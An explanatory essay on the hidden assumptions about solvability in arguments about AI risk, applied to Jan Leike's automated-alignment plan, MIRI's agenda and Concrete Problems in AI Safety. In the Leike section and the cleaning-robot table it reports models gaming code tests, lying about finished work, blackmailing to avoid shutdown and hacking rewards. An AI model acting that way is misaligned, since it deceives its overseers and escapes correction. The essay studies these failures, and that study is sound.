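# How assumptions about whether problems can be solved shape arguments about AI risk

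## What it means to assume that a problem can be solved in parts

A solvability premise is an assumption, stated or not, about whether and how people can solve a problem. A contractor who promises a bridge by spring assumes that a bridge can stand at that spot, that one crew can sink the piers while another prepares the steel, and that an inspector would notice a bad weld. Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence contain similar premises, which the people who make these arguments seldom state. An optimist may assume that researchers can divide the work of making AI safe into parts and finish them one by one. A pessimist may assume that a solution exists but that nobody will find it in time. A critic of both may deny that making AI safe is the kind of problem that has a solution.

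### Alignment and takeoff

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match a stated target, such as its developers' intentions. It is a problem because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and what a system learns can differ from what they meant to teach. For example, a chatbot that earns high ratings for agreeable answers may learn to flatter. The definition doesn't specify who sets the target or whether the target is a good one, so an aligned system could still help someone commit fraud. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement, groups the work of developing trustworthy systems under three headings: defining the system's purpose, building the system, and assessing whether it works as specified.

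*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the word also refers to the speed of that transition. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, puts the end point at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. People disagree about whether takeoff would be slow ("soft") or fast ("hard"), partly because they disagree about when it starts. In 2023 work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured it from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where AI could automate all of them. A takeoff that looks gradual on that measure may look abrupt on one that starts later, at human level. An *intelligence explosion*, which is one way a fast takeoff could happen, is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing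 AI research. The idea is usually traced to an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965.

### Five premises and a bookcase

Someone whose books are piled on the floor buys a flat-pack bookcase with drawers. The *existence premise* is that the problem has a solution that someone could find. The photograph on the box is good evidence for this, since the manufacturer has evidently assembled one. The *division premise* is that the problem splits into parts that people can work on separately, often at the same time, as when one person builds the drawers while another bolts the frame. The *checking premise* is that people can tell when they have solved a part, or the whole, as they can here by seeing whether a drawer slides or sticks. The *recombination premise* is that solutions to the parts add up to a solution of the whole, which is true here because the factory cut the drawers and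 frame to one plan. The *technical sufficiency premise* is that once people have solved the technical problem, the social outcome is good, or nearly so. This holds for the bookcase because the household wanted somewhere to put its books and now has it.

Other household problems each violate one of these premises. If a host has two tables and three guests who all refuse to sit with one another, no seating plan exists. A Rubik's cube has a solution, and anyone can see when the colours match, but six friends cannot solve it by taking one face each, because turning any face changes the four around it.

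Checking fails when, for example, a householder hides a spare key and can't easily tell whether a burglar would find it. A year without a burglary is weak evidence that the hiding place is good, since perhaps no burglar came, and the first strong evidence that it is bad is a burglary. Recombination fails when two doctors each prescribe a drug and confirm that it works, but the drugs together make the patient ill. Solving a part can also leave the larger problem unsolved, as when a couple who quarrel about the washing-up buy a dishwasher that works perfectly and then quarrel about who empties it.

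Division and recombination are easy to confuse. The friends with the cube quickly learn that they cannot work separately, because they get in each other's way from the first turn. The doctors can work separately for months without noticing any problem in how their prescriptions combine. All five premises also depend on how the problem is stated. The host immediately has a seating plan after borrowing a third table, and the doctors' method becomes much safer if a pharmacist reads both prescriptions.

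People who run large technical programmes sometimes state the existence premise outright. The physicist Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. In his 1966 lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, he recalled that before the government began working systematically on reactors, nuclear bombs and radar, somebody had to identify these problems "as being worth solving and as being solvable".

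### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why it helps to work in parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, for a total of 111 small assemblies. If the telephone interrupts Hora, he loses only his work on the group he is assembling.

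Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then finishes a whole watch in about four of every hundred thousand attempts (0.99^1000). Hora finishes a group of ten parts in about 90% of attempts (0.99^10).

Simon reckoned that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long per watch. That is too high by a factor of two, as the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer explained in notes for an MIT course. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, set the sum out as follows. Let p be the chance of an interruption and S(k) the average number of steps it takes to finish a stable group of k parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must assemble the other k − 1 parts, so

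S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / (1 − p), with S(0) = 0,

which works out as

S(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p.

That gives about 2.3 million steps a watch for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. Simon had used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per finished assembly. His lesson still holds, because Tempus's labour grows exponentially with the number of parts, while Hora's grows roughly in proportion to it. But at an interruption rate of 0.1%, the same formula makes Hora only about one and a half times as fast, so working in parts has a large advantage only when interruptions are frequent.

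Simon extended the idea from making things to solving problems with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly would need to try, on average, half of the 100^10 possibilities, or about fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one after another in about five hundred tries. The only difference is that the clicks let the burglar check each dial on its own, and without that check, having separate dials doesn't help. For Simon, a partial result that a problem solver can recognise as progress plays the same role as Hora's stable groups.

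Simon used *near-decomposability* to explain why a real system can be divided into parts. Interactions within each part are strong, while those between parts are weak but not negligible. He pictured a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the entire building.

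One can arrange the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles in a grid, with each room's cubicles side by side. In a nearly decomposable system, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small value. Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems meet this condition, but he thought nature contains plenty of them because things built from stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. He found the same pattern in firms and markets, with the exception of consumer spending, which doesn't form its own block because it has strong links to most other parts of an economy.

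The whole argument depends on that weak interaction between parts. Without it, a finished group of ten parts will not stay finished while the watchmaker builds the next group. Even weak interactions add up over time, so two rooms that hardly affect each other this afternoon will be the same temperature by the end of the week. Hora also has the advantage that somebody has already worked out how to divide the watch. Saltzer points out in his notes that Simon's paper contains no arguments against hierarchy, and he supplies some. One is that the right way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

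### Wicked problems, and problems that lack structure

In 1973 Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that social policy problems cannot be solved this way. They called these problems *wicked* and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of mathematics, chess and puzzles. Four of the ten properties they listed for wicked problems bear directly on assumptions about whether a problem can be solved.

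A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If a city's roads are congested, an engineer may blame too little road, an economist too low a price for driving, and a planner homes too far from jobs. Each description implies its own remedy, and there is no neutral description from which to work out the right one. Nobody can split a problem into parts before settling what the problem is, so the division premise is doubtful from the start. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule like checkmate in chess, and a city stops working on its traffic when the money or patience runs out. There is no immediate or final test of a solution, because a new ring road goes on changing where people live and shop for decades, and what looked like a success after two years may look like a mistake after twenty. Little of the checking premise holds in such cases. Unlike Simon's burglar, who had five hundred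 harmless tries, the city cannot build the road, dislike it and start again, so every attempt has consequences.

Rittel and Webber added that wicked problems have no definitive solutions, only better and worse ones. A planner can accept this and still hold that one road scheme is better than another, so how far it weakens the existence premise depends on whether an argument requires a final answer or only a good enough one. C. West Churchman, who had used the term in print in 1967, argued that wicked problems give operations researchers, who advise managers with mathematical models, a duty to tell those managers in what respect the proposed solutions have failed to tame the problem.

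*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), published the same year, is more hopeful. Simon asked whether artificial intelligence would need wholly new methods for *ill-structured* problems, meaning problems that are not fully defined, for example because they lack a definite test for a solution or a fixed list of possible moves. He did not cite Rittel and Webber, but his answer serves as a reply to them. He first argued that even chess, which seems perfectly well structured, is less so in practice. Nobody can compute the best move, so players rely on rough estimates of a position and revise them when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that hardly any problems are well structured to begin with, and that people give them structure while preparing to solve them.

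Simon described how an architect does it. The client asks for a house but gives no specification. The architect breaks "house" into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. Heating is by then an ordinary engineering problem, and the architect can look up the coldest likely night and how fast the walls lose heat. Simon found the same pattern in a 1920s account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments helped settle the final arrangements. Each had a fairly definite task, and when their requirements conflicted, the departments settled on the compromises that would least impair the ship in round-table conferences.

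Simon warned that designers who work this way tend to neglect the links between subproblems, and that a later decision can undo a requirement that an earlier one had met. The order of work also affects the result. An architect who starts with the façade ends up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon recommended choosing parts that are as nearly self-contained as possible and organising the work so that somebody looks after the major interactions. Here, near-decomposability is something the designer tries to arrange.

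Simon has a decent answer to the missing formulation: people can build one as they go. His examples are a weaker answer to the other three marks. In both, someone has the authority to end the argument, since a client accepts the house and the Admiralty's Board approves the ship. The designers also work on paper, where a bad attempt wastes little but time. If there had been no Board, or if the first draft had been the finished ship, giving the problem structure would still have helped, but it is much less clear that it would have been enough.

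### Technological fixes and the people around them

Weinberg wanted to know whether engineers could bypass some of these social problems. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates his phrase *technological fix* to 1965. It means an invention that removes or shrinks a social problem without first changing people's attitudes or habits. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that solving a social problem requires persuading many people to behave differently, while solving a technical problem involves far fewer decisions. An intra-uterine device requires one decision about birth control, while the pill requires one every day. A safer car protects drunk drivers whom no campaign has persuaded. If nuclear plants could desalinate sea water cheaply, nobody would have to persuade Californians to give up their lawns. Weinberg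 even proposed the hydrogen bomb as the nearest thing to a fix for war, arguing that it appeals to self-preservation and does not depend on people becoming good.

The phrase has since become a term of abuse, and some critics now accuse AI safety research of *solutionism*, a later word for the same habit of mind. But Weinberg himself called technological fixes "incomplete and metastable", granted that they tend to replace one social problem with another, and wrote that technology would never replace social engineering. He claimed that they widen a society's options and give it more time, which is much weaker than the technical sufficiency premise. He did not always keep to that weaker claim. In a later recollection quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he described having seen nuclear energy as the ultimate fix, one that would "forever eliminate quarrels over scarce raw materials".

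Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three conditions for a technological fix to work in *Nature* in 2008, which ASU News summarises in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. The technology must contain most of the causal link between problem and solution; people must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria; and research helps most when it improves an existing standard technique. Vaccines meet all three conditions, but the teaching of reading meets none of them well, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that it had improved even over a century. The second condition is close to the checking premise, and the first describes when it is reasonable to assume technical sufficiency.

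In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Roger Pielke credits the measles vaccine with reducing deaths from the disease from more than 2.6 million in 1963 to 95,000 in 2017. He also notes that vaccination is political and that some people refuse it. Even this very successful fix works only as part of a *sociotechnical system*, which is a technology together with the people, institutions and incentives that determine what it does. For a vaccine, that system includes manufacturers, regulators, insurers who pay for it, schools that ask for vaccination certificates, and parents who trust the nurse.

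*Science and technology studies*, or STS, is the social study of how people make knowledge and technology. Its scholars tend to ask who defined a problem before they ask whether a device solves it. In *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2021) contrasted American subsidies for vaccine makers with what she regards as decades of underinvestment in elder care and nursing homes. She and Pielke need not disagree about whether the Covid vaccines worked. The vaccines went a long way towards solving the problem if it was the virus, but left most of it unsolved if it was the condition of the nursing homes that the virus got into.

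## Finding these assumptions in an argument

Authors seldom state their assumptions about solvability, so readers have to reconstruct them and can easily reconstruct too many. Logicians test whether an argument needs an assumption by supposing it is false and checking whether the conclusion still follows. *Necessary Assumptions* (Gilbert Plumer, 1999) takes an example from the American law school admission test. A railroad that carries both commuters and freight serves neither group well, so a railroad must concentrate on one of them to succeed as a business. To get from bad service to business failure, the argument assumes that a railroad that serves its customers badly will not succeed. If railroads with bad service can prosper, the conclusion no longer follows, so the argument needs this assumption. The broader claim that no business survives bad service would also fill the gap, but the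 argument doesn't need it because it is only about railroads.

Plumer was answering Stephen Norris and Robert Ennis, who denied that any significant unstated assumption is logically necessary. Their doubt is a useful caution, since there is often more than one way to fill a gap in an argument. *The Problem of Missing Premisses* recounts that Ennis had earlier distinguished the assumptions an argument needs from those the arguer uses. This distinction matters here because people who write about AI often believe something stronger than their argument requires.

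### The procedure

1. State the conclusion exactly as strongly as the author does. "Alignment may be solvable" and "alignment will be solved by 2030" need different premises.
2. Number the steps that lead to it.
3. Beside each step, write whichever of the five premises it needs: existence, division, checking, recombination or technical sufficiency. Some steps need none.
4. Mark whether the author asserts the premise, adopts it as a working bet, or denies it. An "if" is often the sign of a bet.
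5. Suppose the premise is false. If the step still holds, cross the premise out.
6. If the step fails, look for a weaker premise that would rescue it.

### Leike's argument in five steps

Jan Leike used to head alignment work at OpenAI and now leads the Alignment Science team at its rival Anthropic. In January 2026 Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, argued that the problem nevertheless "increasingly looks solvable". That is a modest conclusion. It is about which way the evidence points, and Leike adds that there is no guarantee of how things will go. The steps are roughly these:

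1. Developers have made their models better aligned while training them much more intensively.
2. Nobody has to align superintelligence directly. People need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it.
3. Such a model is close, and it will arrive through small improvements, so people will be able to read its work and adjust their safeguards as they go.
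4. Researchers can measure progress in many areas of alignment, which gives an automated researcher something to aim at.
5. If humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

The plan goes back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike co-led, set out to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team aimed to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). The evidence for step 1 is newer.

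Leike had feared that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, would produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide them. Early results were concerning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In 2025 Leike wrote a worried internal memo, which he later said "didn't age well".

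Anthropic's main measure is automated auditing, in which one AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. A separate model then judges the transcript. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced agentic misalignment, the category that includes blackmail, to essentially zero. Leike also considered whether the models did better just because they recognised the tests. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated, the resulting model was both less aware and less misaligned.

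This is good evidence that developers can correct faults they have noticed in models whose work they can read, but weaker evidence of a steady trend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures from that spring on how models handled impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

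### Which premises the steps need

Step 2 needs the division premise because it has people solve an easier part of the problem now and the model they build solve the harder part later. If any model capable of useful research on superintelligence is already as hard to align as superintelligence, there is no easier part to start with, and the step fails. Scott Alexander, in *Links For February 2026*, calls Leike's route the best hope but says it assumes two things. One is the division premise, which he describes as a "golden middle" where models are simple enough to align fully and smart enough to help. The other is that current alignment is deep rather than shallow. Leike asserts the division premise and supports it by pointing to how much of his team's work Claude already does. Claude writes almost all the research code, runs standard experiments, reads most of the transcripts, and has passed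 the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

Whether Leike accepts the premise that people can check alignment research depends on how capable the model doing it is. He accepts it for a human-level automated researcher, because people who do alignment research can read and understand such work. He rejects it for models far beyond that level, where working on alignment would be like trying to raise a score on "an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this the hard problem and says it remains unsolved. His argument therefore works only if an automated researcher takes over alignment research before people lose the ability to check it.

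Step 4 relies on measures such as *performance gap recovered*, which comes from experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 81%, when it could have reached 90% with perfect teaching, then it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. A commenter under Leike's post agreed that researchers can compute this number but doubted that it reflects the hard thing they want to study. Negating the checking premise means supposing the commenter is right, in which case an automated researcher would push the number up and nobody would know whether alignment had improved.

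Leike concedes part of this. He grants that automated alignment research is what he calls a "hard fuzzy task". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, an example from Bowkis and colleagues. The hard ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, as it may be about what an experiment on a small model implies for a large one. Leike's team spent much of 2025 directing its work on scalable oversight at hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI work that people could not judge unaided. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that Anthropic had first pointed its experimental automated researchers at scalable oversight because most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

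So step 4 needs a weaker premise, and Leike offers one. If a model lacks taste, people could train it on examples of good taste, let it try many ideas and filter the findings, or have it replicate the most interesting results several times. If all of that fails, people could keep making the judgement calls themselves, since these take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If that fraction is 5%, automating everything else could make the team up to twenty times faster. But people would still be directing the research, so this supports a different step from the one Leike began with. The fraction of time spent on judgement would also grow, because a team that produces twenty times as many results has twenty times as many to judge.

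### The objection that judgement is everywhere

Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, replied to Leike in a comment, disputing the idea that people can separate taste from the rest of research and handle it on its own. A model writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. These judgements run through all of the work, so nobody can check them as a separate module, and checking every one would take too much work. Pfau is therefore denying the division premise for step 4, and the checking premise fails with it.

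Pfau added that the errors would be correlated. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Pfau also expected errors of judgement to become more common as models take on work that human examples can't guide.

Leike replied in the comments that people will go on evaluating the important results for some time and can adjust their instructions to get around shared errors. He thought most of the small judgements "arguably don't matter that much", but agreed that getting better performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points of the plan. He is probably right that most of the judgements don't matter, but this is of limited help to a reviewer who doesn't know which ones do. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Pfau, give an example of one that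 would matter. An automated researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", and so reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

Bowkis and colleagues also object to the recombination premise, which Leike hardly discusses. The premise is needed because somebody has to combine the separate findings into one judgement of whether the next model is safe before anyone deploys it. Ten papers might each give evidence that the model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Taken as independent, they would look very reassuring. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models come by their behaviour, and that theory is wrong, they can all be misleading even though each is sound on its own terms. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the error. Here, Bowkis and colleagues argue, the first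 clear sign of it might be the behaviour of a misaligned model already in use.

Neither side has settled how serious this is. Leike's answer works best early on, while people still read the important results and know the field as well as the models do. It works less well as the volume of research grows. Training may make this worse, because rewarding a model for work that reviewers approve of removes the errors they catch and leaves the ones they miss. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. The second offers another way to check, since a reviewer who can't judge a finding may still have grounds to trust the model that produced it. But in Leike's plan those grounds come largely from audits of the model, so the quality of the audits matters more.

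### The conditional in step 5

Step 5 contains the existence premise behind an "if". The step would remain true even if no human could ever work out how to align superintelligence, because it only says what would follow if humans could. But the conclusion would lose its support, so it needs the existence premise. Leike adopts that premise as a working bet, and in the comments he leaves the question of how to get far beyond human level for the automated researcher "to figure out". By contrast, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post, asserts that alignment is "a solvable problem, if we get our act together".

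A weaker premise might be enough for the argument. The first automated researcher only needs a method that works for a somewhat more capable successor, which can then take on the next, rather than one that works for every possible superintelligence. This replaces one large existence premise with a series of smaller ones. It also makes the checking premise more important, because an undetected mistake in one generation carries over to the next.

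Step 5 also moves from "humans" to "a researcher". If humans can solve the problem, it may take a large community of researchers who disagree with each other, working over several decades. A model that matches one good researcher matches that community only if many copies of it can do what many different people do. In Alexander's summary of the plan, thousands of researcher-years of effort fit into a few months, which addresses the time needed. Pfau's point about shared errors is a reason to doubt that the copies would disagree in the way different people do.

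None of the five steps needs technical sufficiency, the assumption that solving the technical problem guarantees a good outcome, so that premise can be crossed out. Leike's conclusion is about whether people can make a model behave as its developers intend, and he notes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. Someone who assumed technical sufficiency would not say that so casually.

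### The arithmetic of several premises

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises to find the chance that all of them are true assumes that they are independent, which a list of the premises doesn't show. If five premises each have an 80% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If one underlying fact settles all five, so that they are either all true or all false, the chance is 80%.

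The general rule is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains. Writing U for uncertainty, which is one minus probability,

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n).

If five premises are each 80% likely, their uncertainties add up to 100%, so the rule guarantees no minimum chance that all five are true. If each is 95% likely, that chance is at least 75%. How the premises are connected therefore matters much more when each is merely likely than when each is nearly certain.

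| Chance of each of five premises | Least possible chance that all hold | If independent | If they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Leike's premises are connected. Checking, recombination and the handover in step 2 are all more likely if people can still read and judge the models' research, and all less likely if they can't. So 33% is probably too low for someone who gives each premise 80%, although nobody knows by how much.

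Correlation makes a set of premises more likely to all be true, but it weakens evidence that is supposed to provide backup. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all miss the same faults, it is still 20%. Someone who argues that Leike's premises are correlated, and so have a joint probability above 33%, should also ask whether his tests are correlated.

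Forecasters have made mistakes by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 74% on prediction markets. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, uses this case to illustrate what he regards as a general error. He argues that people forget to ask how likely each stage is given that the earlier ones have happened, and that they overlook other routes to the same result. He adds that they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Commenters objected to calling this a fallacy, and one recalled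 that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament broke questions into stages all the time.

The same dispute has come up over the risk of extinction. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by multiplying the probabilities of five stages: 90% that someone builds superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts it down after a warning, and 80% that it is then able to overpower humanity. Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, replied that multiplying probabilities can just as easily produce an alarming estimate. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of a catastrophe at some point is 63%.

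Counting premises is a poor way to refute a conclusion. If a premise is false, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

### Common mistakes

Readers can easily attribute premises to an argument that it doesn't need. For example, Bentham's Bulldog was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees with the reviewer that the book's core argument does not depend on how fast takeoff is, so showing that takeoff will be slow would not refute it. Readers also add unneeded premises when they mistake alternatives for requirements. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train models for hard fuzzy tasks: better oversight, and training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over. If each had a 50% chance of working and they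 were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one worked. A reader who thought both were necessary would put the chance of success at 25%.

People also mistake research bets for beliefs. A scientist can spend years on a method that has a one-in-five chance of working, if success would be valuable enough. Similarly, a company can test whether AI agents can repair common alignment failures, as Anthropic does, without believing that such agents can align a superintelligence. A person's willingness to rely on the premise that a problem can be solved is better evidence of belief. *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research and expected current strategies to be enough. He was relying on the premise, as would a company that deployed a model because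 its automated researchers had approved it, though the company's decision would have far more at stake.

"Unsolved" and "unsolvable" are the easiest of all to confuse, partly because people on opposite sides use "unsolved". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, called a post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but opened it by judging most current language models "pretty well aligned". Harms is far more pessimistic, but describes the position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". The hope is that a global ban on further progress would give alignment research time to catch up, and it makes sense only if a solution might exist.

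Someone can believe a problem is solvable and still doubt that it will be solved. Transformer also reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Russell accepts the existence premise but is still worried because he doubts that anyone will make the companies do the work. Leike makes a similar distinction near the end of his post: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

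## Checking plans that divide alignment into technical subproblems

Researchers were dividing alignment into subproblems years before anyone could consider giving the work to an AI model. The oldest of the main plans treated alignment as a problem that required new mathematics.

### MIRI and the diamond problem

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. The agenda names three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates when programmers correct its design. Most of the agenda concerns the first challenge, which Soares and Fallenstein split into four topics. These are how an agent can model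 a world that contains the agent itself, how an ideal agent makes decisions, how to reason without time to work out every logical consequence, and how to reason about an agent more intelligent than oneself.

MIRI picked its problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. In its main example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. A brute-force method is known for a simpler task, in which the machine has to maximise a score that comes from a box it cannot tamper with. The machine treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that contradict its observations, favours the simple ones that remain, and takes whatever actions they predict will score highest.

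The machine is given no score for diamond, so it would have to look inside its own model of the world and count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. But its hypotheses are opaque programs with no atoms labelled in them. Even if the atoms were labelled, the labels would have to remain usable after the machine discovered quantum mechanics and stopped treating atoms as basic. More computing power doesn't solve either problem, so MIRI concluded that a concept was missing.

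MIRI used chess as its precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that, given unlimited time, would play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. By MIRI's count, Deep Blue took another forty-six years, but its designers could not have started without the idea of the tree.

The agenda depends on a strong form of the existence premise, because it assumes that a compact theory of intelligent agency exists. Chess is limited evidence for this, because it has fixed rules and a definite end. The agenda also depends on the division premise. Soares and Fallenstein say they chose problems that were open to immediate progress, neglected by other researchers, specific to alignment, and unsafe to delegate to a machine. The first criterion is sensible for a small institute, but the problems people can work on now may not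 be the ones that matter most.

These plans are weakest at the step where the solutions to the subproblems have to be combined. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding both of the abstract problem and of why a practical system would solve it, and they said the second part must wait until practical designs exist. MIRI's researchers later found a striking answer to one of their four topics, reasoning under logical uncertainty. Their algorithm, described on MIRI's *Research* page, treats each logical statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true, and reads the share's price as a probability. No trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits against those prices. The algorithm didn't show how to align a neural network, and without the second part of the theory, researchers couldn't tell how much closer it had brought them to doing so.

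MIRI never assumed that technical work alone would be enough. It wrote that designing the right system is useless if nobody builds it, and that the rest of the problem is global coordination, which it chose not to work on.

MIRI has since reversed that choice. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a different and mostly unpublished programme, which looked for a basis for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this newer project had "largely failed", and that he couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The original agent-foundations team lasted until June 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the team because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results in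 time. A strategy update from MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports six new papers on technical governance, along with interviews and other public appearances. MIRI changed course because it thought too little time was left, and it hasn't given up the existence premise.

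### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues started from the machine learning of their day. They thought that talk of superintelligence made discussion needlessly speculative, and that researchers could already run experiments on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

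| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The right objective is too expensive to consult often | Throw out a stray phone because it cannot ask about every object |
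| Safe exploration | The robot has to try things in order to learn | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The place of use differs from the place of training | Clean an office with harsh factory chemicals |

This is the plainest form of the division premise, and the paper acknowledges that the parts are hard to check. To limit side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then the robot will also resist changes that people make. The designer might instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is a poor baseline for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. A third idea is to penalise the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how much information its actions transmit to the world. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as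 a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. Each formula can pass its tests in a toy environment and still miss what the designer cared about.

Many of the methods for handling distributional shift that Amodei and colleagues review assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. They point out that this assumption is untestable and can lead to silent failures. So they themselves doubt that solutions to some of their five problems can be checked.

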